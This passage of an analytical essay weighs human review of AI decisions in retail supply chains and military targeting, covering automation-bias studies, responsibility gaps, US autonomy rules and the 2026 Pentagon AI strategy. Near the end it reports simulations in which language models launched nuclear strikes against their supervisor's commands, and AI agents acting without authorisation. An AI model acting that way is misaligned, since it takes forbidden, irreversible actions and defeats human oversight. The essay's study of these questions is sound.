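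Even useful local knowledge may be worth less than better software. Columbia Business School's *Dealing Data* describes a company that let its staff adjust prices locally. Researchers estimated that prices set centrally and optimised for each market could have earned up to 27 per cent more profit than the staff's prices did. This is an upper estimate, not the result of a trial. Still, it suggests that a company should ask whether it can build its staff's knowledge into the software before concluding that they must keep making the decision.

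### People and AI together

Overriding a stock forecast is a narrow task, so experiments on other kinds of decision are a useful comparison for these results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To put different measures on one scale, the paper used Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results vary. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of five points.

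People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The loss matters more than the gain to a company that already owns the software. Even if people do better with AI, that alone doesn't give a hospital or an army a reason to keep the person.

The average hides a sharp split. Where people were better than the AI at the task, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same design and an AI with the same accuracy for different tasks:

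| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI combinations that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. Someone who can barely tell a fake hotel review from a real one would therefore also be unable to tell a good AI recommendation from a bad one. If that is right, the human check works worst where the software most outperforms people. This supports the premise that machines will come to do the gatekeeper's step at least as well as people, because each improvement in the software adds to the tasks where it outperforms them, as it already does with fake hotel reviews but not with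 identifying birds.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI, using an almost entirely different set of studies from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). *Confirmation bias* notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall loss or gain when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023, but the 2026 results show that the losses have not disappeared.

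The shortfall rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. The analysis also excludes simple predictive models, so it covers chatbots better than it covers the software that forecasts chicken sales. The older analysis is probably the better guide to that software. But the two analyses agree, and a single flaw could not easily explain both results.

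In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when the two divided the work, for example by handling different parts of the task. In 2024 only three experiments had assigned the parts in advance, too few to show anything. The new evidence is still a correlation, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. But it fits the override studies. A buyer who tells the software about the roadworks and lets it calculate the order contributes what she knows without adding her arithmetic errors.

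### Accuracy is not the same as harm

A gatekeeper could lower accuracy and still be worth keeping. In the experiment with hotel reviews, people reduced the AI's accuracy from 73 to 69 per cent, which meant 40 more mistakes in every 1,000 reviews. Suppose officers had the same effect on 1,000 proposed targets, because they rejected 60 real targets and stopped 20 strikes on civilians. Most people would think the system had improved, even though its accuracy had fallen.

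Human reviewers can also add mistakes of the more harmful kind. If officers stop 20 strikes on civilians but approve 20 others that the software had ranked too low to propose, the number of strikes on civilians stays the same. Justifying human review on the grounds that one kind of mistake does more harm than the other therefore requires counting the two kinds separately, which most of the pooled experiments don't do.

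Participants in these experiments usually chose the final answer, whereas many gatekeepers can only refuse. A reviewer who can only refuse cannot turn a harmless recommendation into a harmful one, except by blocking something people need. A veto over strikes is therefore safer than the power to substitute another target, but a veto over food deliveries can be less safe than the power to change the order, because refusing a delivery leaves the shelf empty.

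### Learning which recommendations to doubt

The participants in most of these experiments had little chance to become good reviewers. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed all 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study lasted one session, with 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Participants saw the correct answer after each case in only 10 of the 74 papers. Similarly, a buyer who never saw the sales figures would not learn when to doubt the forecast.

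When participants got this feedback, the human-AI combination tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), and without it, slightly worse (*g* = −0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero. The contrast was larger when the AI also explained its recommendations. With feedback, *g* was 0.30, though the range of uncertainty still included zero. Without feedback, it was −0.31, which is clearly below zero. A plausible reading is that explanations make recommendations more persuasive whether or not they are right, and people learn to spot the bad ones only if they find out how earlier cases turned out.

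None of the studies varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so Berger and colleagues rightly call for experiments that do. Feedback also does not always work. In an experiment by Lim and O'Connor, cited by Fildes and colleagues, people kept adjusting forecasts while a display showed them that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. Besides telling reviewers their results, organizations may need to limit how often reviewers can intervene, or at least discuss with them why they do.

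Reliable software makes it harder for reviewers to learn, because they encounter few errors. A reviewer who checks 40 recommendations a day encounters two errors a day if 5 per cent are wrong, but only one every five weeks if one in 1,000 is wrong. With errors that rare, she also has little reason to keep looking for them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a research review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors from automation bias when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

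It is harder to say whether reviewers also lose skill over months or years. Sessions with 30 cases are too short to show whether this happens, how fast it happens or whether practice reverses it. Vaccaro and colleagues say their 2026 estimates do not establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention. A decline is plausible, since a buyer who no longer calculates orders gets no practice at it, but it remains a weakly supported part of the argument that people could not take their decisions back.

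An organisation could test its own reviewers fairly cheaply by adding a few known errors to the recommendations each week, blocking them from going any further, and recording who noticed them. This would give reviewers regular practice and immediate feedback, and would show whether the share they caught was falling. Without the test, the organisation would discover a fall only through its accidents. In the example with 50 errors, a fall in the careful reviewer's catch rate from 80 to 50 per cent would reduce the value of her check from £26,200 to £11,200.

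### Automation bias in a military task

In the main experiments on military reviewers, people identify aircraft. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as wing shape. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. They then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

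People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with a recommendation. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that the probability of changing an answer in response to an AI's recommendation was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. The researchers suggest that a little knowledge gives people confidence in AI before they know its limits.

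Changing an answer on advice is not always a bias, because someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take the advice. In the five practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing hidden, participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers, when guessing would have given them 2.5. The experiment is therefore better evidence about people who don't know how to do the task than about trained operators.

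Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original sample of similar age and education. The cadets changed their answers in 14 per cent of rounds, against 23 per cent for the public. They were nearly twice as likely to change an answer when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested as when it was described as still in training, while the young members of the public made almost no distinction. It made little difference to the cadets whether the adviser was an AI or a person.

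A commander would want a reviewer to pay attention to how well a system has been tested, but the study gives less support to the idea that military training produces this habit. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the comparison group from the public, so they had better reasons to keep their own answers. The public answered in 2022, before chatbots were widespread, and the cadets answered three years later. The cadets were also not randomly assigned to West Point. They are future officers who took a survey of about 12 minutes for a small amount of course credit, so their answers may not show how serving officers would decide whether to kill someone at the end of a long shift.

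Trusting a machine too little can also kill people. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 made the opposite mistake and trusted a system that was wrong. An instruction to trust the machine less might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped the airliner. Both crews needed a way to tell whether the machine was right in that instance, and more than a minute or so to use it.

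A decision to escalate a crisis, unlike the identification of an aircraft, often has no right answer that anyone can check. Researchers can give officers and language models the same crisis in a war game and count how often each chooses force. The counts would show which is more likely to escalate, but not which is mistaken, because nobody can replay the crisis to see where restraint would have led. Delay usually counts against a human check, but in a crisis an hour's wait may reveal that a radar track was an airliner. A person who only slows the exchange could therefore be useful, even if she judges no better than the software, unless a real attack is on its way.

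### What each chain gives its reviewers

Commercial supply chains could give their reviewers enough time, because few orders are too urgent to wait an hour. Companies often choose not to, since most orders do not merit an hour of anyone's attention. Having a buyer skim every order instead wastes money. It is reasonable to save the time for the few decisions that staff can improve, such as those about new products, promotions and whether to release suspect food.

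Armed forces could usually give their officers more time to review fixed targets such as buildings. One Israeli officer described 20-second reviews of the names Lavender produced. Kahn and colleagues consider early reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect", and think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, longer reviews would have made less difference than a stricter standard of proof.

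Amazon made its managers justify their overrides, which discouraged them from overriding at all. The forecasting studies suggest that this is sometimes justified, because many overrides should be discouraged. But the requirement should apply to the small upward changes that tend to do harm, and a planner with firm news of a promotion should be able to act on it at once. In targeting, wrongly approving a target is usually a worse mistake than wrongly refusing one, so an armed force that wants written reasons should require them when an officer approves a doubtful target, but not when an officer refuses one.

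Both chains have less independent information than one would expect from the number of people involved. A merchant who has talked to garages has some, as does a quality controller with a thermometer, but a planner looking at the same sales history as the software has none. Armed forces employ many people who could supply it, including imagery analysts, translators and lawyers, but it helps only if it reaches the officer who can refuse, and at Minab it did not.

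The two chains differ most in the feedback people get on their decisions. Fildes and colleagues could score every change a planner made because the sales figures arrived whether the planner had been right or wrong. A quality controller who rejects a crate can send a sample to a laboratory. A commander has no comparable way to check a decision. Damage assessment may show that the missile hit the building without showing who was using it, and an officer who refuses a strike seldom learns whether she spared a family or let a launcher escape.

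An armed force could keep watching a sample of the fixed sites that its officers refused to strike and tell those officers what it saw. It could also tell them what inquiries found about the strikes they approved. Monitoring the sites would take drones and analysts away from other work, and it would not help with targets that move, such as trucks. Without it, though, an officer can review targets for years and not know how often she was right to refuse.

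## Responsibility, dignity and the power to refuse

Feedback and time can make an officer a better reviewer, but if software still makes fewer mistakes than she does, accuracy is no reason to keep her. Many people would want her there anyway, so that someone is answerable when a strike goes wrong, or because they think it degrading for a machine to kill a person. Davidovic notes that others doubt machines can apply laws of war that people wrote for other people to carry out. An older reason to keep her, unrelated to AI, is that a person can refuse a wicked order.

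### When nobody is to blame

Usually, a machine's operator is responsible for what it does when it works as specified, and its manufacturer is responsible for defects. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that this rule is fair only because each controls what they are responsible for, and that they lose this control when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory.

Matthias's examples are civilian. In one, a lift system that constantly adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and nobody in the building told the lift to do it. A system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so the failure isn't a defect either. Blaming anyone would therefore be unjust, which leaves a gap in responsibility. Matthias thinks it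 unrealistic to give up such machines, and notes that societies already use taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that were nobody's fault.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, takes the problem to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned, and a human pilot who did the same would face trial. His argument has four premises:

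1. People can fight a war justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. It is unfair to blame the programmers, because a machine that learns and chooses will do things they could neither predict nor control.
3. It is unfair to blame the commander, to the extent that the machine really chose its own target.
4. Blaming the machine is empty, because nobody can punish a thing that does not suffer.

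If all four premises are true, using such a weapon is wrong. Sparrow defends the first premise mainly as a matter of respect. He argues that enemies are owed at least someone who answers for their deaths, and that their relatives are owed the reasons. He adds that armies would behave much worse if no one could be prosecuted. He accepts that every war has some accidental deaths for which no one is to blame, and objects only to weapons that make such deaths typical.

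One reply is that the commander remains responsible. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire knows that some shells will land off target, and people hold him responsible when they do. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, likewise treats an autonomous weapon as a tool and argues that existing moral ideas about war are enough to assign blame. Sparrow answers that armed forces want these weapons because they choose targets, which a shell cannot do, and that the officer has less control the more the weapon chooses.

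But the officer does control whether to launch the aircraft. Launching it was reckless if tests showed that it sometimes attacks surrendering troops, or if nobody tested it. The responsibility gap remains only where the aircraft was thoroughly tested and still failed in a way nobody expected. Such cases look much like the accidents that Sparrow accepts.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* raises a different objection to Sparrow's argument, that it rests on an incoherent idea of the weapon. Either the machine makes real decisions and is a candidate for blame, or the decisions belong to the people behind it. Sparrow's best defence is his comparison with child soldiers. A child sent to kill someone makes choices that the commander does not fully control, yet is too young to bear the blame, so an agent that makes its own choices but cannot be blamed for them is at least possible.

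Sparrow's comparison of autonomous weapons to child soldiers also helps his critics. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting children and using them in fighting. Prosecutors did not have to show that he controlled what each child did. A state could similarly prosecute an officer for sending an autonomous weapon into a situation it could not handle. That would still fall short of what Sparrow wants, because Lubanga was convicted of recruiting and using the children, not of each killing they carried out.

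Companies are easier to hold responsible, because the law can make them pay for damage without proof that anyone was at fault. Compensation is enough for an executive who missed a meeting, but it does much less for the family of a soldier killed while surrendering.

### A person who absorbs the blame

An organisation can also close the gap by putting somebody's name on the decision. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, warns that the nearest human operator can then take the blame for a system she barely controlled. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

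At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the core. Operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, so they shut off pumps that would have cooled the core. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. The operators had made mistakes, but managers had saved money on valve testing and tolerated a recurring blockage for weeks rather than shut down the reactor.

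Rules can produce the same result. Elish discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. She explains that certification treats an autopilot as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Under this standard, when a handover fails, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was switched off in self-driving mode. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The backup driver, who had been looking down, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She bore some blame, but her job was to spend hours monitoring a system that seldom required her to act, and people do that badly.

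Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. Blame went to the software and the manufacturer. The technicians could not see the fault, and investigators had spent months on the case before the public heard of it. Elish expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, well-publicised accidents, when journalists and officials want a quick explanation.

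The buyer with 3.6 seconds per order and the officer with 20 seconds per name could both easily become crumple zones, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. Keeping them could even be worse than having nobody sign off, because after a disaster their employer can dismiss them and leave the process unchanged. If nobody had signed off, investigators would have had to ask who designed the process.

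### Two conditions for meaningful control

If a signature is not enough to distinguish a person in control from one who is merely present, something else must. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) draws on the philosophy of free will. On one influential theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting under a potent drug or a severe phobia fails this test, even though the action came from their own brain. The paper extends the idea to processes that include machines and proposes two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, *tracking* and *tracing*.

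The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to relevant changes in the facts or in people's moral reasons. The system must register any children at the target and must not report children who are not there. It must also get the right answer for the right reason. One image classifier told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs and would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

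The strike at Minab failed this condition even though several people took part in the process, because the outdated database would have given the officers the same file whether or not there were children in the building.

The tracing condition requires that the outcome lead back to at least one person who properly understood the system and their own responsibility for it. That person need not act at the last moment. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. A pilot who will depend on an automatic collision-avoidance system ought to find out beforehand whether it will let her do what she should in an emergency. If the designers made that impossible, they are responsible instead.

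On this account, having a human in the loop does not guarantee control and may not be necessary for it. The engineer who set the depot's temperature limit could meet both conditions if she understands the sensors and revises the limit when the products change. The buyer who approves 500 orders with one click meets neither condition for any single order.

How reliably a system must track the facts depends on its purpose, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give no general threshold. They also allow the reasons to come from any human in the chain, including designers and legislators, but leave open whose reasons should prevail if they disagree. As they acknowledge, people can have meaningful control of a system and use it for bad ends, so a cruel army could pass both tests.

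### Whether a machine's killing is an insult

The argument from dignity concerns the victim. Its premises are that nobody may kill a person without grasping that a human life is at stake, and that a machine can't grasp this. If so, a machine wrongs the person it kills even when he is a lawful target and the machine makes no mistakes. The Holy See, among others, holds that it is wrong in itself for a machine to control life and death. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) makes the related argument that autonomous weapons fail to express respect for enemy combatants, or express contempt for them.

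A reply with almost the same title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that accepted weapons are no different, since artillery shells and landmines can't understand anything either.

This objection is easier to answer for mines than for shells. Sparrow condemns anti-personnel mines too, partly because nobody who lays them decides who will die. The defence of shells is that a shell doesn't choose anybody, and the gunner who fires it knows what killing is. But a gun crew shelling a square on a map knows only that people will probably die there, and a commander who launches an autonomous weapon into an area knows that too. If this general knowledge is enough for respect in the crew's case, it should be enough in the commander's. If it isn't, the argument also counts against a good deal of ordinary warfare, and against the officer who spent 20 seconds on each name on a list.

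Understanding what killing is can also make a killing worse, as when a guard who knows what he is doing shoots a prisoner out of hatred. Few people would call an otherwise lawful strike a crime because the pilot was bored. This counts against the objection, made by the philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, that an autonomous weapon can't act for the right reasons.

The dignity argument still counts against weapons that select people by matching them to a profile, but it gives no reason to put a person in charge of a ship's gun that shoots at missiles. Even against weapons that target people, dignity seems the weakest of these reasons for human control, because someone who would die if a human decided and live if a machine decided would presumably choose the machine.

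### Petrov and the people who said no

On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the system, which was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He was right; the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds.

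Petrov's case is the most famous argument for keeping a person between a machine and the decision to go to war, but it is an awkward example of refusal. He doubted the data, and nobody had ordered him to do anything cruel. A more accurate system would have made his doubt unnecessary. He also had no authority to launch anything, so nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

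The argument from refusal concerns cases where the system works and the order is clear, but somebody still won't carry it out. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. Armed drones would have carried out the same orders. Large-scale wrongdoing has always needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom can withhold it, and a ruler with enough machines to carry out orders would no longer need those people.

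Suppose that a massacre needs 200 people and that each has a 2 per cent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all 200 comply is then 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2 per cent. But one refusal stops the massacre only if nobody can take the refuser's place. *Ordinary Men* (1992), by the historian Christopher Browning, describes a massacre in which refusers could be replaced. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion let his men opt out before they shot the Jews of Józefów, in occupied Poland. About a dozen of nearly 500 did so at the start, and the rest killed some 1,500 people.

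Refusal therefore protects people mainly when many refuse together, as in Moscow, or when the refuser holds a post that is hard to fill. Staff numbers are weak evidence of who decides, but they matter here because a headquarters with 20 people has fewer who might refuse, leak the plan or later testify than one with 2,000. Engineers could build a similar safeguard into weapons, for example by programming them not to fire at hospitals. But whoever controls the software could remove that safeguard from every weapon with one update, and would have to persuade only the people who write the update.

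People also disobey humane orders. In March 2012 an American sergeant, Robert Bales, left his base in Afghanistan at night and murdered 16 civilians. A machine does not get drunk or want revenge, and if soldiers break humane orders more often than cruel ones, replacing them might reduce the killing. Nobody has a reliable count of either kind of disobedience. But a soldier acting alone may kill dozens of people, while a government whose forces all obey can kill hundreds of thousands, so even a small chance that soldiers' refusal would stop the government could outweigh a fair number of crimes by individuals. This argument for keeping human soldiers depends on who is in power, and it will seem strongest to people who don't trust their own government to remain decent.

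Machines have also been less obedient than the comparison implies. On several occasions in 2026, AI agents did things their developers had not authorised. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites simulations by Xu and colleagues in which language models launched nuclear strikes in defiance of their supervisor's commands. An army that replaced soldiers with such systems would still face some disobedience, but would lose the soldiers who refuse orders on grounds of conscience.

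### Which reasons apply to a supply chain

Responsibility, dignity and the power to refuse don't matter for most commercial orders. If a system orders forty surplus crates of chicken, nobody's dignity is harmed and the retailer bears the cost. Responsibility matters more when the chicken is contaminated. The danger of a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for failures they had little control over, is just as great in a depot as in a military headquarters. For example, a quality controller who has to sign for 500 crates an hour is there partly to take the blame if something goes wrong.

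The power to refuse also matters in commercial supply chains. A driver who won't load a trailer that is too warm protects customers, and a clerk who sees false temperature records can report them. A company that automates both jobs saves on wages, but it also removes two people who could witness such problems.

Dignity becomes relevant when a decision is about a person's needs instead of a firm's stock. So does the person's interest in having a chance to hear the reasons and get the decision changed, an interest that has little place in the military debate.

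### Rationing food between three towns

Suppose a flood has closed a port, and a region of 100,000 people has 80,000 rations a day. A government agency lets software divide the rations among three towns. The software was written for a grocer, so it allocates food in proportion to last year's sales.

| Town | People | Share of last year's sales | Daily rations | Rations per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
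| Harbour town | 50,000 | 60% | 48,000 | 96 |
| Market town | 30,000 | 30% | 24,000 | 80 |
| Hill town | 20,000 | 10% | 8,000 | 40 |

The hill town is poor, and its people used to buy much of their food from farms and street markets that the data does not cover. A human official using the same sales figures would send the same 8,000 rations, so putting her in the loop would not help the town unless somebody could tell her the figures were wrong.

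The town's residents would get more from an explanation. If the food agency publishes its rule, anyone in the town can see what is wrong with it. Keeping the rule secret would do as much damage as complicated mathematics. *Human Rights Watch's Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists commercial secrets, missing documents and untrained staff among the causes of opacity, along with the workings of the model. All of these could affect a food agency.

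An explanation is little use without a right to appeal, and appeals about food have to be quick. The agency could hold back 5 per cent of the rations, or 4,000 a day, for urgent corrections. This would reduce the hill town's ordinary share to 7,600 a day, but if the town received the whole reserve while a panel decided whether to change the rule, it would have 11,600, or 58 rations per 100 people. The panel should be able to change the rule for every town in the same position, not only the one that complained.

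Appeals have their own bias, because the harbour town probably has more lawyers, so the agency should also automatically review any town that gets much less per person than the average. A fixed rule has an advantage here over an official with discretion, who might favour the town where her family lives.

Responsibility still matters, but it belongs to whoever chose last year's sales as the measure. The system also fails the tracking condition, because the hill town's ration would stay the same even if 10,000 flood victims moved there tomorrow. Someone at the agency should have to answer for both faults, but that person doesn't need to approve each day's deliveries.

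The exception is deliberate starvation. If the government set the hill town's share to zero to punish it, an appeal panel that the government appoints would do little to help. Depot managers and drivers could still send food unless the system locked them out. That is a reason to keep some people in the chain who can, in practice, release food, even if they almost never do.

The people in a building that an officer is about to strike have no comparable appeal, because they don't know about the decision beforehand and afterwards it is too late. An inquiry can explain a death and lead to compensation for the family, and Human Rights Watch is right to ask for accessible forms of redress, but only a review before the strike could help the victims themselves. The case for a prior human decision is therefore much stronger in targeting than in rationing.

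### If the machine spares more civilians

Suppose, though, that 100 civilians die in 1,000 strikes that people approve, and 60 die in 1,000 comparable strikes that software selects by itself. An armed force that still requires human approval is then choosing 40 more deaths. It may do so for the sake of responsibility or dignity, but those 40 people would benefit little from either.

Matthias describes a civilian case of the same problem. A program looks for lung cancer in microscope images and is meant for poor rural areas without a senior pathologist. An area with such an expert would not need the program, so requiring one to confirm every result and take responsibility for it would leave patients with no test at all.

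If the figures are right, the argument is very hard to resist. Sparrow could reply that responsibility also saves lives, because officers who fear prosecution take more care, but a fair count of the 100 and the 60 would already include much of that effect. Anyone who still insists on a human decision-maker has to say how many additional deaths they would accept to uphold the principle.

However, these figures could be misleading in two ways. First, if software makes strikes so easy that the force carries out 3,000 instead of 1,000, the lower rate produces 180 civilian deaths, 80 more than before. Second, comparing software with an officer who has 20 seconds makes the software look better than it should, and the force itself may have created the hurry. Human Rights Watch argues that an armed force can't use time pressure it chose as an excuse for missing precautions. The fair comparison is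 with an officer who has adequate time and evidence.

Third, the figures describe the software as its present owner uses it. A system that can reliably tell civilians from soldiers to spare them can also find civilians for a government that wants them dead. The 40 lives are a benefit in the wars a state expects to fight, while the power to refuse protects against a state that has changed. Weighing one against the other requires a guess about politics that no test of the software can provide.

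The choice is also less stark than the example suggests, because a force can require both the software and a person to approve a strike, so that either can stop it. For the same list of proposed strikes, this arrangement can't kill more civilians in the strikes themselves than the software would alone. Its drawbacks are delay and wrongly refused strikes, some of which would have saved lives. These drawbacks are usually small when the target is a fixed building that will still be there tomorrow. But when a missile is a minute away from a ship with 200 people on board, waiting for a person could kill all of them, so the objection holds in that case.

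## Rules that require a human decision and whether they hold

No sensible rule would make a ship's crew wait for approval when a missile is a minute away. The argument that competition will remove humans from slower decisions assumes that no rule will restrain the competitors. A trading halt on a stock exchange shows that a rule can, because it stops every trader at once. Most rules meant to protect human decisions require less than a halt does, or don't cover the competitors that matter most.

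### The American directive

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The wording dates from the first version in 2012 and has been central to the American position at the United Nations, according to a commentary by CNAS (2023), a Washington research institute.

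The requirement covers weapon design and does not oblige anyone to approve a particular strike. The Arms Control Association points out that neither version defines "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service interprets the requirement as requiring human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of each shot. On that reading, a commander who sends drones to attack any radar in a valley for two hours has exercised her judgement, even though she doesn't know which radars they will hit.

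The approvals the directive does require come much earlier. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and a similar group must approve it again before it enters service. A major change to its algorithms or intended targets requires a new review. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator.

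Those rules do limit what engineers may build, but they have wide exceptions. The senior review does not cover guns like Phalanx if an operator supervises them and they defend a crewed ship against missiles or other objects. It also does not cover weapons that attack only what a person has selected. The directive as a whole excludes software that is not part of a weapon, so it would not apply to a system like Maven, which listed the school at Minab as a target. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic notes that the directive also does not bind the CIA, the police or border guards.

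An official who ignores the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons may face discipline inside the department, but no independent body enforces the directive, and the department's leaders can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Congress has passed two reporting rules, but neither requires a person to approve a strike. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to report any change to the directive within 30 days, and the act for 2025 requires yearly reports until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys.

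### Whether the January 2026 strategy changed it

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* claims that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI memorandum "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgement. The public text does not support this. In its six pages, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, mentions neither Directive 3000.09 nor human judgement. In July, Tan's (2026) *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still treated the department's definitions as current, though in need of an update. The memorandum also has a classified annex, so outsiders cannot rule out a change there.

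The memorandum makes the directive easier to set aside. It orders officials to align all AI policy guidance with its aims, and it creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with "authority to waive non-statutory requirements". The directive is department policy, not statute, and the memorandum does not exempt the senior approvals for autonomous weapons from the board's authority. It also lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate.

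The Pentagon is giving officials reasons to adopt AI quickly. Its AI office will rank projects by speed and impact, and future funding will depend mainly on how much people use the systems and what effect they have. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding. New models should reach the forces within 30 days of public release. An officer who wants another month to learn where a new model fails would therefore risk her project's ranking and funding. This pressure comes from the department's own budget rather than from a rival, the source usually cited in the competitive argument.

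The Department of Homeland Security still bars its staff from relying solely on AI output for an arrest, a search or a refusal of benefits. But its revised policy allows its chief AI officer to waive any requirement, including the list of prohibited uses, as long as the exception complies with the law and government-wide policy, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*.

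The Pentagon requires human approval more strictly for critical AI-written code than for the targets of autonomous weapons. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since 8 September 2026, a person has had to review and approve every AI-generated change to code that is critical for safety or security. That would include changes to a missile's safety software, but Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous weapons, does not require a person to approve each target.

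### What auditors found in ten projects

The Pentagon set out six tenets of "responsible AI" in a 2021 memo. They call for department-wide oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office surveyed ten AI projects and found that six teams had identified risks. It also asked officials about the tenets. Four of the ten officials said their projects' requirements did not align with them, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the systems in use, KJZZ reports. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage.

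Even if the auditors had picked the ten projects at random, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with a rate anywhere from about 17 to 69 per cent across all the Pentagon's AI projects. The findings are also about the tenets, so they do not show that anyone broke Directive 3000.09.

A project that departs from the tenets faces no specific consequence. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, described them as a memo that the department has signalled it wants people to follow, not an instruction. By February 2026 the Pentagon had filled three of the ten posts it had authorised for the division that teaches staff about the tenets, which left one person for every hundred projects. The department accepted the auditors' two recommendations, to clarify the oversight office's duties and to address the staff shortage. It had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after the report came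 out.

### A supplier that set its own limits

The January memorandum also orders officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Defense One (2026) lists "responsible AI" among the obstacles the strategy would remove, but the strategy's text redefines the term in a separate passage. That passage rejects suppliers' usage policies that limit lawful military applications. No American statute bans autonomous weapons in general, so "any lawful use" can include them.

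Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI soon signed a contract allowing "any lawful use". The formal designation followed on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

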